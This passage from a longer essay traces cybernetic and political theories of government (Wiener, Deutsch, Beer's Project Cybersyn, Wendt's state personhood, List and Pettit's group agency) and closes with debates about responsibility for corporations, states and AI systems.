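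Some people who noticed still let the system run. Monash Lens' *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme* suggests that people tend to trust an automated answer because they dislike uncertainty. This may explain some of the silence, but it hardly explains the silence of officials who removed the word "averaging" from a Cabinet paper.

### Arendt and artificial intelligence

The lawyer Raymond Sun points out in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. It applied a rule simple enough for a schoolchild to check. It therefore makes sense that the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) proposed that departments publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, so that independent experts can examine them. The Commission also proposed a body to audit such systems and better ways for front-line staff to raise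 concerns.

Publishing the algorithm would help less with a trained model, because nobody wrote its rules. An auditor could still measure how often it wrongly finds a debt, but might not find anyone who decided it should make those mistakes.

Ela Kušar argues that Arendt's rule of Nobody thrives in an era of technological advance. Dan McQuillan, in *Resisting AI* (2022), compares AI in public services to the thoughtlessness Arendt saw in Eichmann, because it carries out instructions without reflecting on what they do to people. This is unfair to Arendt, who blamed Eichmann because he was a person and could have thought. The comparison better fits an official who stops thinking about a case once the software has produced a result.

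Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since the scandal protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes. Arendt's approach has a similar limit. A judge can ask the official who installed a program why he agreed to become a cog, but cannot ask the program. If that official honestly believed the program worked, the outcome may be much the same as in 2026, with serious maladministration and hardly anyone guilty. A government could name someone in advance to answer for each system's mistakes. That would give the student somebody to complain to, though one official could not have checked 20,000 notices a week.

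## Government as a feedback system: from Deutsch to Project Cybersyn

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Norbert Wiener (1950), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held that a person whom an organisation uses as a cog or a lever "is in fact an element in the machine", even though the person is flesh and blood. He meant this as a description, not as the excuse that officials offered after the war when they pleaded that they had only been cogs. He had in mind armies, corporations and government bureaus, which the critic Lewis Mumford would later call megamachines. Because the claim is about how an organisation uses people, a clerk typing out an eviction order stops being an element in Wiener's sense if he pauses to ask whether anyone has warned the family.

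### The governing machine

During the Second World War, Wiener worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. A gunner has to fire at the place where the aircraft will be, and use each miss to correct the next shot. Engineers call this correction feedback. A thermostat uses a simpler form of feedback when it turns the heating off once the room is warm. Wiener thought that animals and machines both control themselves through feedback, and his 1948 book *Cybernetics* named the study of such control.

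Within weeks the French newspaper *Le Monde* printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar whom Futuribles' *DUBARLE Dominique* describes as trained in mathematical logic. Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would collect figures on production and markets, combine them with the average psychology of the population, and calculate what was likely to happen next. He compared politics to a game in which the state would be the best-informed player at every level. The state could then offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation, and it would not need to send soldiers because anyone who refused would lose.

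Dubarle wrote that "Hobbes' Leviathan was nothing but a pleasant joke" compared with the artificial man he described, which would know more than anyone inside it. Hobbes's artificial man was stronger than a natural man but no wiser than its sovereign.

He did not expect the machine soon, because people change the rules of politics while they play, partly in reaction to what has just happened. His example was the Gallup poll's failure in the American election of 1948. He thought the game would be stable enough to calculate only if a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the masses, or if people had enough goodwill to leave their decisions to a few players with arbitrary privileges. The second condition is close to Hobbes's covenant, except that people submit out of goodwill rather than fear.

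Wiener replied that such a machine was far too crude to take control of humanity by itself. The danger was that some people would use it to control the rest, or that leaders would adopt political techniques as narrow as if a machine had conceived them. He thought groups of men on both sides of the Cold War were already doing this by applying game theory to policy in a machine-like way. His warning about the people who use machines does not depend on how good the machines are, but his reassurance about the machine itself was based on the technology of his day, when he considered a chess program that looked two moves ahead a serious proposal.

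He also warned about badly chosen goals. In W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, a father wishes for two hundred pounds and receives it as compensation for his son's death at a factory. Wiener thought a machine that could not learn would follow its instructions just as literally, while one that could learn would not necessarily decide as people would. He said the same of organisations made of people. Robodebt is a fair example, because ministers asked for savings and the system produced them by claiming money from people who owed nothing.

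### Deutsch on steering

Karl Deutsch, a political scientist born in Prague, had a long association with Wiener, according to Alker in *The powers and pathologies of networks*. The National Academy of Sciences' *Karl Wolfgang Deutsch* (2024) records that he laid the basis for *The Nerves of Government* (1963) during a fellowship in California in 1956–57. In the preface, excerpted in Politika Peru's *The nerves of government*, Deutsch proposes to study the state's nerves rather than its muscles, and to treat government as a matter of steering more than of power. Hobbes's state also had nerves, which were reward and punishment and moved its limbs, but Deutsch's nerves also carry back information about the results of the state's actions.

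Deutsch judged governments by four quantities that engineers use to describe a gun tracking an aircraft. Load is how far and how fast the situation changes. Lag is the delay between news of a change and the response to it. Gain is the size of the correction. Lead is the distance from its target's last reported position to the position the government correctly predicts and aims for.

Suppose a government wants 100,000 tonnes of wheat in its stores and has had 80,000 for some time. Its reports arrive a month late, which has the same effect as a slow response. Each month it buys or sells some fraction *g* of the gap in the latest report, where *g* is the gain:

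next month's stock = this month's stock + *g* × (100 − last month's stock)

The results, in thousands of tonnes, depend heavily on *g*.

| Month | Corrects the whole gap | Corrects half | Corrects a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 85 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | 90 |
| 3 | 120 | 105 | 93.75 |
| 4 | 100 | 105 | 96.25 |
| 5 | 80 | 102.5 | 97.8 |
| 6 | 80 | 100 | 98.75 |

The government that corrects the whole gap reaches its target after one month. But its report still shows 80, so it buys another 20, which brings the stock to 120. When the surplus appears in the reports, it sells for a month too long, and the stock keeps swinging between 80 and 120. If the government corrected more than the whole gap, the swings would grow. Correcting half the gap overshoots a little and then settles, and correcting a quarter approaches 100 without passing it. With up-to-date reports,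 the first government would have reached the target in one month and stayed there, so correcting the whole gap does harm only because the reports are late.

A cautious government has trouble with a heavy load. If the amount of wheat needed rises by 5 a month, and news of the rise arrives a month late, the government that corrects a quarter of the gap each month ends up permanently 20 short. It can close the gap by forecasting the rise and buying 5 extra each month, which is what Deutsch means by lead.

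Deutsch defined power unusually, as "the ability to afford not to learn". *Learning Capacity and Creativity in Politics* (Deutsch, 1966) recounts a view that the Athenians, who had too many people for their soil, coped by taking up olive growing and long-distance trade. A city strong enough to seize its neighbours' grain could have gone on farming as before. The Australian officials also had this kind of power. They corrected the debts that a tribunal threw out, but kept issuing others by the same method. They could ignore the rulings because the people in debt paid for the mistake.

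The wheat example assumes a target of 100, but much of politics is an argument about what the target should be. Wiener had already seen this difficulty when he complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" and little "know-what". He told of an engineer who bought an expensive player-piano because the mechanism fascinated him, though he had no particular interest in the music. A theory of steering can explain why a government keeps missing its target, but it is of little use to a citizen who thinks the target is wrong.

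### Ashby's law and Beer's five levels

Governments also have to cope with the many different things that can go wrong. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby defined a system's variety as the number of distinct states it can be in. His law of requisite variety, from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), holds that a controller needs at least as much variety as the system it is meant to control.

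Suppose a ship's doctor may face nine illnesses, and each of her medicines affects each one differently. With three medicines, her patients will end up in at least three different conditions (nine divided by three), however well she chooses. To bring them all to the same condition, health, she needs nine medicines.

A controller with too little variety can acquire more, for example by hiring staff, or can ignore some of the differences between cases. Robodebt ignored differences, and its averaging removed the ones that benefits law depended on. Ashby's law implies that an overstretched office will have to lose some detail, but it doesn't identify which detail the office can safely lose. No one can measure the complexity of a human organisation in kilobytes, as the writer Dan Davies concedes in an interview in Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), so outside engineering the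 law serves more as a warning than as a method of calculation.

Stafford Beer, a British manager in the steel industry, read *Cybernetics* in 1950 and spent much of his career applying it to firms. His solution to the problem of variety was to deal with most of it where it arises. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972), he set out a "viable system model" with five levels based on the human nervous system. In a chain of bakeries, the shops are system 1 and largely run themselves. System 2 carries figures between them and upwards, so that two shops do not count on the same delivery van. System 3 is the operations manager, who keeps the chain working from day to day. System 4 is the planners, who might notice that people are eating less bread. System 5 is the board, which sets the direction and balances the operations manager's needs against the planners' proposals.

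Managers at the higher levels intervene only when those below them cannot fix a serious problem in time. Beer thought the same five levels existed inside each part of an organisation, and also in cells, firms and nations. This claim is hard to test, because someone determined to find five levels in an organisation can usually find them.

### A country to try it on

Salvador Allende became president of Chile in November 1970, intending to introduce socialism by constitutional means. By the end of 1971 his government had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. It divided the jobs of running them among its coalition parties, with little regard for competence. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at CORFO, the state development agency, wrote to Beer for advice, and Beer came to Santiago in November 1971.

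In *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, Medina (2006) describes how Beer explained his model to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and followed the biology easily. When Beer reached system 5, the place he had reserved for the president, Allende leaned back and said, "At last, *el pueblo*", meaning the people. Allende was giving the people the place meant for him, but Hobbes would have said that whoever speaks for the people occupies it.

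The team named the project Cybersyn, from "cybernetics" and "synergy", and planned four parts. One was a network that would connect the nationalised firms to Santiago by telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines and similar links. Medina reports in *Project Cybersyn* that the state telecommunications company had 400 of these machines in storage. They mattered because Chile was short of foreign currency and the team could use only one mainframe computer.

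The second part was statistical software. Engineers visited the factories and chose about five figures to track in each, such as raw materials used. They also planned to measure "social unease" by the share of workers absent. Each day the program would compare new figures with old ones and estimate whether a change was temporary or the start of a trend. It would ignore normal results, but if something looked wrong, it would at first warn only the factory's manager. It would alert higher officials if the manager had not solved the problem within a set time. Beer called setting this time limit "designing freedom".

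The third part was a computer simulation of the economy, on which officials could try out policies. The last was an operations room with seven inward-facing chairs in a circle, surrounded by screens. The chairs had large buttons instead of keyboards because Beer assumed that the men using them could not type. He also wanted workers' committees to use the room.

Most of this never came into regular use. The simulator stayed experimental, and the team finished only a prototype of the room. The software produced its first printout in March 1972, but the warnings did not work as Beer had designed them. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office processed the factories' figures each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the individual managers.

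The telex network did work. In October 1972 an association of 40,000 truck drivers went on strike against plans for a state-owned competitor, and shopkeepers, bank clerks and others joined them. Flores set up an emergency centre, where officials used the telexes to learn which roads were open and where fuel and food were running short. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day. A CORFO official later credited the network with co-ordinating the 200 trucks still loyal to the government. After the strike, officials used the network to compile a daily report on the economy from figures a few days old. This greatly reduced what Deutsch called lag, since they had previously waited about six months for such figures.

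During a second truckers' strike, in August 1973, the network could again show which roads were open but could not stop attacks on the trucks. On 8 September Allende asked the team to move the operations room into the presidential palace. Three days later the armed forces overthrew the government, and Allende died in the palace. Officers tried and failed to understand Cybersyn, then dismantled the room.

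### What Cybersyn achieved

The evidence that Cybersyn helped the economy is thin. Allende's message to Congress in May 1973 reported that the system included, "to some degree", 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, which brought in half the sector's revenue. That figure measures the system's spread, not its effect on output. Inflation and shortages grew worse throughout. There is much stronger evidence that the telexes helped the government during the strike, though it comes largely from people who had worked for the government, some of whom spoke to Medina thirty years later. The network did not settle the crisis, which the government ended by bringing three senior officers into the cabinet.

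Medina argues that the engineers were modelling an economy that kept changing, with only some of the variables they needed. They tracked production, while the government was struggling with inflation, hoarding, a lack of foreign credit and American hostility. By Ashby's law, a system with about five numbers for each factory could not control all of these, and Flores himself concluded as much after the first strike.

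Opponents at the time worried that Project Cybersyn would control too much. A right-wing Chilean magazine told readers that the government was controlling them by computer. *New Scientist* printed a letter from Herb Grosch, an American computing expert, who called the concept "beastly" but doubted that the team could have built it. The military government of Brazil and the government of South Africa invited Beer to build a similar system, which upset him.

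The fear was exaggerated, given how the system worked in practice. Each firm sent Santiago a handful of figures, once a day at most, and factory managers often forgot to send them. But it was a better criticism of the design than Beer admitted. A factory's independence consisted of a grace period before its superiors heard of a problem. Engineers in Santiago set the length of that period, and a less scrupulous government could have set it to zero. Benadof's office had more or less done so already by sending results straight to CORFO, apparently without meaning any harm.

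Beer knew that the tools could become "instruments of oppression" if someone used them without the rest of his scheme. He wanted workers to build the models of their own factories. He also proposed putting meters in a sample of homes so that people could register pleasure or displeasure during a politician's televised speech. But Medina found that engineers often talked down to workers or dealt only with managers, and that most workers never heard of Cybersyn. One of the engineers wrote to Beer that what they had made was "not even a halfway revolution".

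### Accountability sinks

Davies, a former banking regulator, returned to Beer's ideas in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024). He describes an accountability sink as an arrangement that produces decisions for which no identifiable person is responsible, which is close to what Arendt meant by rule by Nobody. The essay *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a shipment of 440 ground squirrels that reached Schiphol airport in Amsterdam in April 1999 without the right import papers. Nobody could send them on to Athens or back to Beijing, so airport staff put them through an industrial shredder.

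Davies set out to condemn such arrangements but changed his mind about some of them. He told Salon that nobody could run an industrial economy if individuals had to take every decision personally. People also want a judge to follow the law rather than private opinions, even though the judge can then say that the law decided. Davies objects to sinks that cut off complaints. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes him as writing that for a sink to work, "it has to break a link" between the person affected and the system. The designers of the Robodebt letters did this when they left off the phone number.

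Davies's remedy also differs from Arendt's. She wanted a person to answer for each wrong, whereas Davies says the feedback link needs rebuilding, not accountability as such. A working phone line could have spared many Australians a false debt without establishing who was to blame for the scheme, but only if somebody answering the calls had to act on them.

The Niskanen Center's *When politics dams feedback* uses the Colorado River to make this point. It argues that the authorities there ignored Mexico, small farmers and indigenous peoples because of power and politics, and that better communication would have changed little. Deutsch would probably have agreed, since by his definition the powerful are those who can hear a complaint and do nothing about it. Davies's remedy needs something to penalize ignoring people, such as a court or an election.

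According to Profile Books' *The Unaccountability Machine*, Beer thought people should regard organisations as artificial intelligences, able to take decisions distinct from their members' intentions. Davies revives this idea. DeLong (2024), an economist who admires the book, writes of "profoundly alien leviathans" that boss people about while making them rich. Davies is more careful, saying in New Books Network's *The Unaccountability Machine* that a system is not conscious and has no incentives, only "consistent patterns of response to stimuli".

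On that description, an organisation need not be a group agent. The wheat stock swings between 80 and 120 only because the state's reports arrive a month late. Every official involved wants it to be 100, but an outsider who saw only the stock might think the state was speculating in grain.

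## Are states persons in international politics?

Diplomats are often in that outsider's position. They see a neighbouring country buy grain or move troops, and they have to tell their own government what the neighbour wants. Lawyers also treat states as actors. A treaty binds France, not the president who signed it, and the International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states. Scholars of international relations write about states that fear one another and pursue their interests, yet most of them, if pressed, would deny that a state has a mind.

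In *The state as person in international theory* (2004), the political scientist Alexander Wendt argued that scholars conceded too easily that talk of state persons is only shorthand. If it is, they could replace it with descriptions of individuals and lose nothing, but otherwise they would lose knowledge by giving it up. The question also matters to liberals, because it is easier to argue that only individuals ultimately have rights if states are nothing over and above individuals. Wendt accepted this principle about rights but warned that it might need a different defence.

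### The day before the invasion

In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt had already declared that states are people too. His main example is that anyone who believed on 21 June 1941 that the German state intended to invade the Soviet Union would have correctly predicted what millions of people did the next morning. Wendt argued that it would be a miracle if an idea that predicts so well referred to nothing real. Physicists accept quarks for a similar reason, because quarks explain what people observe even though nobody sees them.

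The example is weaker than it looks. Hitler had signed the directive for the invasion in December 1940, so a spy who knew only that he intended to invade and that the army would obey him would have made the same prediction.

Wendt thinks a structure becomes an agent when its members share an idea of it as a "we" and it has a procedure for making decisions. The procedure must get people to co-operate without working out each time whether they benefit, and it must make their acts count as the group's. A soldier who thinks a war is foolish may still march because he accepts that the decision binds him. Hobbes could have agreed with nearly all of this and still denied that the state has a will apart from its sovereign's.

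Wendt admits that states differ from people. A state can do contradictory things at once, because its ministries have their own aims. Its intentions may be easier to read than a person's, since officials publish organisation charts and argue in public. States can also merge, as the two Germanies did, or split, as Czechoslovakia did.

### Intention, life and feeling

In the 2004 article, Wendt asked separately whether a state has intentions, is alive and is conscious. He was confident only about intentions.

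Reductionists such as the philosopher Michael Bratman hold that a group's intention consists of its members' intentions and their knowledge of one another's intentions. Wendt raises several objections. Describing what American citizens intend as citizens already requires mentioning the United States. A group can also pursue a policy that its members go along with only to avoid conflict, and it can keep the policy after every member has been replaced. Finally, no individual can carry out sanctions or a war alone, and Wendt thinks people can intend only what they control. This last argument seems unconvincing, because a president can intend a war much as a conductor intends a symphony.

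In 1999 Wendt proposed instead that a state supervenes on its members, which means that it depends on them without being identical to them. If the members of two states had exactly the same intentions, the states would too. But different sets of members could also produce the same state intention. By 2004 he preferred a stronger view, emergence, in which individuals' thoughts also depend on the group's. He cites a study of navigation on a US Navy ship, where the calculation is spread across the crew and their instruments. Similarly, states know how to fight a modern war even though nobody knows how to do every job in it. Wendt concludes that states have minds if thinking is just computation.

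Wendt compares states with organisms on five features to decide whether states are alive. States are distinct individuals with their own histories, their parts depend on the whole, they maintain their boundaries, and they decide which outside information matters to them. But they don't reproduce genetically, and their citizens can outlive them, whereas a rat's severed leg dies. Wendt therefore calls a state a superorganism, like a beehive. One of his reasons is that young people die in wars for their country before they have had children, which is hard to explain if natural selection works only on individuals. However, conscripts may fight because they fear being executed if they refuse, and citizens, unlike bees, can apply for asylum elsewhere.

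Wendt doubts that states are conscious, at least if physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical, is true. When journalists write that a state is angry, only its citizens feel the anger, each in their own body. He thinks anyone who claims that the state itself feels anger would have to give up physicalism, a possibility he leaves for another work.

### Wendt's critics

The *Review of International Studies* published Wendt's article alongside three by his critics. Patrick Thaddeus Jackson reversed the slogan, arguing that people are states too. MacKay and Levin take him to mean that individual people are socially constructed actors as much as states are. Wendt replied with the example of medieval European courts that put animals on trial. The courts treated the animals as persons, but this did not enable the animals to understand the charges.

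Iver Neumann objected to Wendt's comparison of states to organisms. *Beware of organicism* (Neumann 2004) discusses Wendt's claim that states have a sense of self, which Wendt traced to the stories their members tell about them. Wendt understood Neumann to be warning that organic language favours self-contained things over the relations between them. Wendt replied that an organism has to keep rebuilding its own boundary, so the comparison draws attention to how states make their borders.

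Colin Wight accepted half of Wendt's position, holding that "the state is real, but that it is not a person" (quoted in Franke and Roos, *Actor, structure, process*, 2010). He sees the state as a structure that gives people powers and limits how they can use them, but only the people in its offices act. When a policy has a result that no official wanted, he calls the result an unintended consequence and sees no need to suppose that the state wanted it. This describes the swinging wheat stock very well. Franke and Roos agree with Wight and add that only human beings are actors, partly because only they have bodies and can reflect on themselves.

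Peter Lomas was more hostile, arguing in *Anthropomorphism, personification and ethics* (2005) that Wendt's thin idea of a person leaves out morality and so misdescribes human beings. He doubted that any state had ever been the perfect corporate agent Wendt described, and thought such a state would be suspect. Wendt complained in *How not to argue against state personhood* (2005) that Lomas had never engaged with his central points.

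Wendt was right that Lomas had not shown that states lack intentions, but Lomas had found a problem with the word "person". Wendt treats "actor" and "person" as synonyms, so his main claim is only that a state has aims and acts on them, which is also true of a fox stalking a rabbit.

### Three officials and two questions

The best evidence that a group can have a view of its own is a voting puzzle that Philip Pettit named the discursive dilemma. Wendt mentions it only in a footnote, but Pettit and Christian List based much of their book *Group Agency* (2011) on it.

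Three officials have to decide whether to impose sanctions on a neighbouring country. They agree that they should impose them if and only if the neighbour has broken a treaty and sanctions would make it stop.

| | Has it broken the treaty? | Would sanctions work? | Impose sanctions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second official | Yes | No | No |
| Third official | No | Yes | No |
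| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each official is consistent, the majority votes are inconsistent with one another. Two of the three officials think the neighbour broke the treaty and two think sanctions would work, but only the first thinks both, so only one vote supports the conclusion. If the committee had to explain its decision to the neighbour, it could not defend what the majority had voted for.

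The committee can become consistent by voting only on the two premises and accepting whatever follows. It then imposes sanctions that two of its three members oppose. With a third premise, such as whether the country can afford sanctions, it could adopt a policy that nobody supports. If each member rejected a different premise, all three would oppose sanctions, but every premise would pass two to one.

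The committee could instead vote only on the conclusion and reject sanctions, but then it would have to abandon the majority's view on at least one premise. If it had already announced in March that the neighbour broke the treaty and in April that sanctions would work, the officials would have to choose in June between contradicting one of those statements and overruling their own majority against sanctions.

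List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure can guarantee complete and consistent answers to connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent combination of members' opinions, counts the members equally and settles each question by the same rule. A group that wants such answers whatever consistent opinions its members hold must therefore treat some questions differently from others, or some members differently from the rest.

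This shows that to discover the committee's policy, one has to know both whether its members favour sanctions and what rule they follow. Two committees with the same opinions but different rules would do opposite things. Wendt's claim about supervenience therefore holds only if the members' intentions include their commitment to a rule.

It is much weaker evidence for a group mind. Anyone could work out the committee's answer from six votes on the premises and a rule, and only the officials have done any thinking. To count as a group agent, the committee would also have to act on its answers over time. If the two opponents lifted the sanctions at the next meeting without reconsidering either premise, the committee's voting procedure would hardly have given it a policy.

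The puzzle also doesn't apply to a state in which one person decides. It therefore doesn't support Wendt's favourite example, the invasion of the Soviet Union, because Hitler could be consistent about that decision on his own.

### Whether the United States is conscious

Wendt thought physicalism made a conscious state unlikely. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws almost the opposite conclusion in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015). By "materialism" he means roughly what Wendt calls physicalism.

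Schwitzgebel begins with rabbits, which materialists think are conscious because they have brains and bodies much like ours. He argues that materialists should also accept that aliens who behaved as we do would be conscious, even if they were built very differently. He imagines some whose thinking takes place in detachable limbs that signal to one another, and others with millions of ants in their heads in place of neurons. If a conscious being can be spread out in space and made of smaller creatures, it is hard to say what the United States lacks. The country takes in information and responds to it, and in a 2012 post on a draft of the paper, he adds that it even produces reports and criticisms of itself.

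He doesn't insist on the conclusion. A reader could accept it, reject materialism, look for a reason the United States is different, or distrust this whole style of metaphysics.

In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), François Kammerer proposed that, roughly, a whole is not conscious if its sophisticated behaviour depends on its parts' having ideas of that whole. An American soldier acts as he does partly because he has an idea of the United States, whereas a neuron has no idea of the brain. Schwitzgebel objects in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that this principle looks ad hoc and might not exclude every real group of people. It also makes a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, so a country might become conscious if its citizens stopped thinking about it.

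In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) tentatively argues that the people in a state are conscious but the state isn't, even if it is a group agent. The argument relies on integrated information theory, which holds that a system is conscious to the degree that it holds information as a whole, beyond what its parts hold separately. The cells in one brain are much more tightly connected than officials in different ministries. Many neuroscientists dispute the theory.

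A simpler reason for doubt is that the consciousness of individual people already explains the self-criticism Schwitzgebel mentions. When a government department publishes a report admitting its mistakes, a conscious person wrote the report. Nobody inside the alien's head writes its sentences. This doesn't prove that the United States feels nothing, but it removes much of the evidence that the country feels something.

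Adam Lerner brought the argument for state consciousness into international relations in *What's it like to be a state?*. *Awkward States* (2022), on the blog Duck of Minerva, said that Lerner had argued well for a conclusion that perhaps nobody needed. Jackson replied in *A state of mind is a contagious thing* that any evidence for consciousness already presupposes it, because an observer who describes a state's behaviour as voluntary has already assumed that the state is conscious. Jackson would treat the question as a moral one, about whom we regard as beings like us, and asked whether a conscious state would act any differently from one that wasn't. Lerner answered that he had wanted to explore how far scholars already rely on the idea of consciousness when they treat states as actors.

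### Holding a state responsible

International lawyers can judge whether a state is responsible for an act without settling whether states are persons. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on when a state is responsible for breaking international law. They are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Under the articles, a state is responsible if an act is attributable to it and breaks one of its obligations. The articles don't generally require intent, although particular obligations may, such as the prohibition of genocide.

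The main task is deciding which acts belong to the state. Under Article 4, whatever an organ of the state does in that capacity is the state's act, whether the organ is a cabinet or a border guard. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey orders. The commission's commentary cites the case of Jean-Baptiste Caire, a Frenchman in Mexico whom Mexican officers shot in 1914 after he refused to give them money. Nobody had authorised them to rob him, but a claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because they had used their position as officers. Hobbes's London merchant, by contrast, owed nothing on the loan her agent took out without permission.

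Article 11 covers acts that a state adopts afterwards. The International Court of Justice held that the militants' seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979 became Iran's own act only once the government had approved it and decided to keep the hostages. In its commentary, the commission noted that an act of a state must involve some action or omission by a human being or a group.

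The articles establish who owes reparations, but not whether or why the state deserves blame. Toni Erskine, a scholar of international relations, argued in 2001 that many states are moral agents, meaning that they can understand a duty and act on it. Her test requires a body to have an identity beyond that of its members, a way of making decisions, continuity over time and a conception of itself as a unit. One advantage of this test is that it excludes bodies that cannot respond. People often call on "the international community" to stop a massacre, but it cannot make decisions, so nobody will carry out a duty assigned to it.

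List (2019) similarly holds in *Group Responsibility* that some organised groups bear responsibility that does not reduce to that of their members. This view could help assign responsibility where no individual seems guilty enough. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An inquiry found carelessness at every level of the company, but the prosecution of the company for manslaughter collapsed because the law required a senior individual to be personally guilty. If the law had allowed the company itself to be at fault, the court would not have needed to find such an individual.

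The philosopher Matthew Baddorf rejects this kind of view. According to *What it might be like to be a group agent*, he argues that a group cannot be conscious, that nothing without consciousness has a mind, and that nothing without a mind can be accountable. List agrees that groups cannot be conscious, so he has to deny that accountability requires consciousness. This is plausible for compensation and fines. It is harder to see what it would mean to blame something that cannot feel guilt, except that blaming it may make its members change their procedures.

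Sean Fleming's *Leviathan on a Leash* avoids the problem by not attributing a group mind to the state. Fleming calls views like Erskine's the agential theory of state responsibility, and the lawyers' approach the functional theory. He thinks the agential theory is too demanding, because a state can owe reparations without having intended anything. The functional theory requires only that someone held an office, and he thinks the state's subjects must also have authorised that person's government. If an invader installed a puppet cabinet that nobody in the country accepted, Fleming could deny that its loans were the country's debts.

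His theory suits debts, treaties and reparations, where the main question is who must pay. It is less satisfying to victims who want the state to be condemned as well as made to pay. They would have to condemn the individuals who gave the orders, many of whom may be dead by the time anyone admits what happened.

### AI systems beside group agents

Wendt remarked in 2004 that the usual model of a rational actor, with beliefs, desires and choices, applies to machines as well as people. In an article on group agency and artificial intelligence, List (2021) developed a parallel between companies and some AI systems. Both are agents that pursue goals and affect people without being human, and both may cause harm for which no individual seems responsible. He tentatively concludes that an AI system, like a company, could under certain conditions be a responsible agent and hold limited rights. He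 thinks a stronger moral status might be justified if AI systems ever became conscious, but considers this very hypothetical.

List would let people use autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers had made it capable of moral judgement, or if someone had agreed beforehand to accept liability for what it does. For example, an army that wanted an autonomous sentry gun might have to get its defence ministry to accept liability for every shot. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that the first option is too demanding, given how technically difficult it is and that there are other ways to check an AI system's quality. It also doubts that the second adds much, because an agreement can plausibly fill the gap in responsibility only if there are independent grounds for holding the ministry responsible as a group, in which case the ministry was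 already answerable.

Erskine is more worried that people will blame a machine that cannot bear responsibility. The programme of the University of Oxford's *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025) lists a talk in which she distinguished the moral agency of human beings, institutions and "synthetic" agents to avoid misplaced responsibility. She thinks synthetic moral agents are possible in principle, but that existing AI systems do not qualify. If a general says that the targeting software chose the house, then on her view the software cannot be responsible for the choice, and he and the army should be questioned about it.

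At the same meeting, David Storrs-Fox asked whether a group of humans and AI systems could be blameworthy. The sanctions committee would reach the same decision if a program cast the third official's votes, and List and Pettit's proof doesn't require voters to be human. The committee might still be responsible for the sanctions if the two remaining officials understood the choice and could have stopped it. If they habitually voted with the program, it would be hard to say that the committee controlled anything.

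## Runciman's thesis that states and corporations were the first handover of power

Runciman (2023), in *The Handover*, argues that people first gave power to artificial agents centuries before computers existed, when they built modern states and corporations. They built them to make their lives safer and richer, came to depend on them, and can't be sure of controlling them. If he is right, AI is the second set of artificial agents to which people have given power. Officials who always vote with a program, for example, have given it their decision even though they still sit on the committee.

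### Pyramids and neurons

Lewis Mumford thought the first machine made of people was about five thousand years old. In *The First Megamachine*, he argued that the kings of Egypt could not have built the Great Pyramid without one. Their workers had no wheels or pulleys, yet the sides of the base, each about 755 feet long, differ by less than eight inches. Mumford meant "machine" literally, and used an engineer's definition of it as a set of resistant parts, each with its own task, that transmits motion and does work under human control. He thought the king's workforce met this definition because scribes and overseers passed on the orders and the gangs followed them exactly. He estimated that it had the power of 100,000 men, or about 10,000 horsepower. It held together only while people believed in the king.

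Mumford believed that modern governments had revived this "megamachine", and that building rockets was their version of building pyramids. Harrington (1968), reviewing one of his books, objected that this claim was either too weak or too strong. Historians already knew about large organisations with a division of labour, if that is all a megamachine is. But treating rockets and pyramids as the same kind of project ignores everything that is new about rockets. The same objection could be made to Runciman's thesis.

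In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), according to Suber's review of the book, the historian of science George Dyson argued that all intelligence is collective, as a human mind emerges from neurons that are not themselves intelligent. Dyson thought a global intelligence was emerging from the links among people and their computers, and he began his history of the idea with Hobbes. In a passage that Runciman quotes, he called Leviathan a "diffuse, distributed, artificial organism".

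The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers applied the idea to companies in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012). He thought that people who feared a robot takeover had overlooked corporations, which already fit a leading textbook's definition of an intelligent agent. By 2017 Runciman was presenting the comparison to AI researchers, in a talk on artificial agency called *States, corporations, thinking machines*.

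### Crossing the river

Runciman starts his argument with an exercise from management training courses. The players have to cross a carpet that stands for a poisonous river, stepping only on sheets of paper, and the gaps are too wide for anyone to cross alone. They need to pool their strength, by helping one another across, and their judgement, by agreeing on a route. Many groups pool only one of these. The labourers who hauled stone for the pyramids pooled their strength but had no say in the plan, and Runciman thinks much the same of the migrants who built the stadiums for the 2022 World Cup in Qatar. Mathematicians who work on a problem together pool only their judgement.

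Runciman thinks Hobbes's state is more like an algorithm than a robot, because a robot has a body and a state does not. Following the state's procedures is supposed to produce safety, much as following a recipe produces food. Dyson goes further and reads the state as a kind of neural network that combines its members' thoughts into something greater. Runciman rejects this reading because Hobbes never credited the state with an intelligence of its own. Hobbes thought that crowds and parliaments were usually stupider than the people in them, and he wanted a state that would work even when fools ran it.

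Runciman argues that the state is an artificial agent whose decisions are as wise or as foolish as human ones but have much larger consequences. A decision to fight a neighbour may lead to a broken nose when a man makes it and to millions of deaths when a state does.

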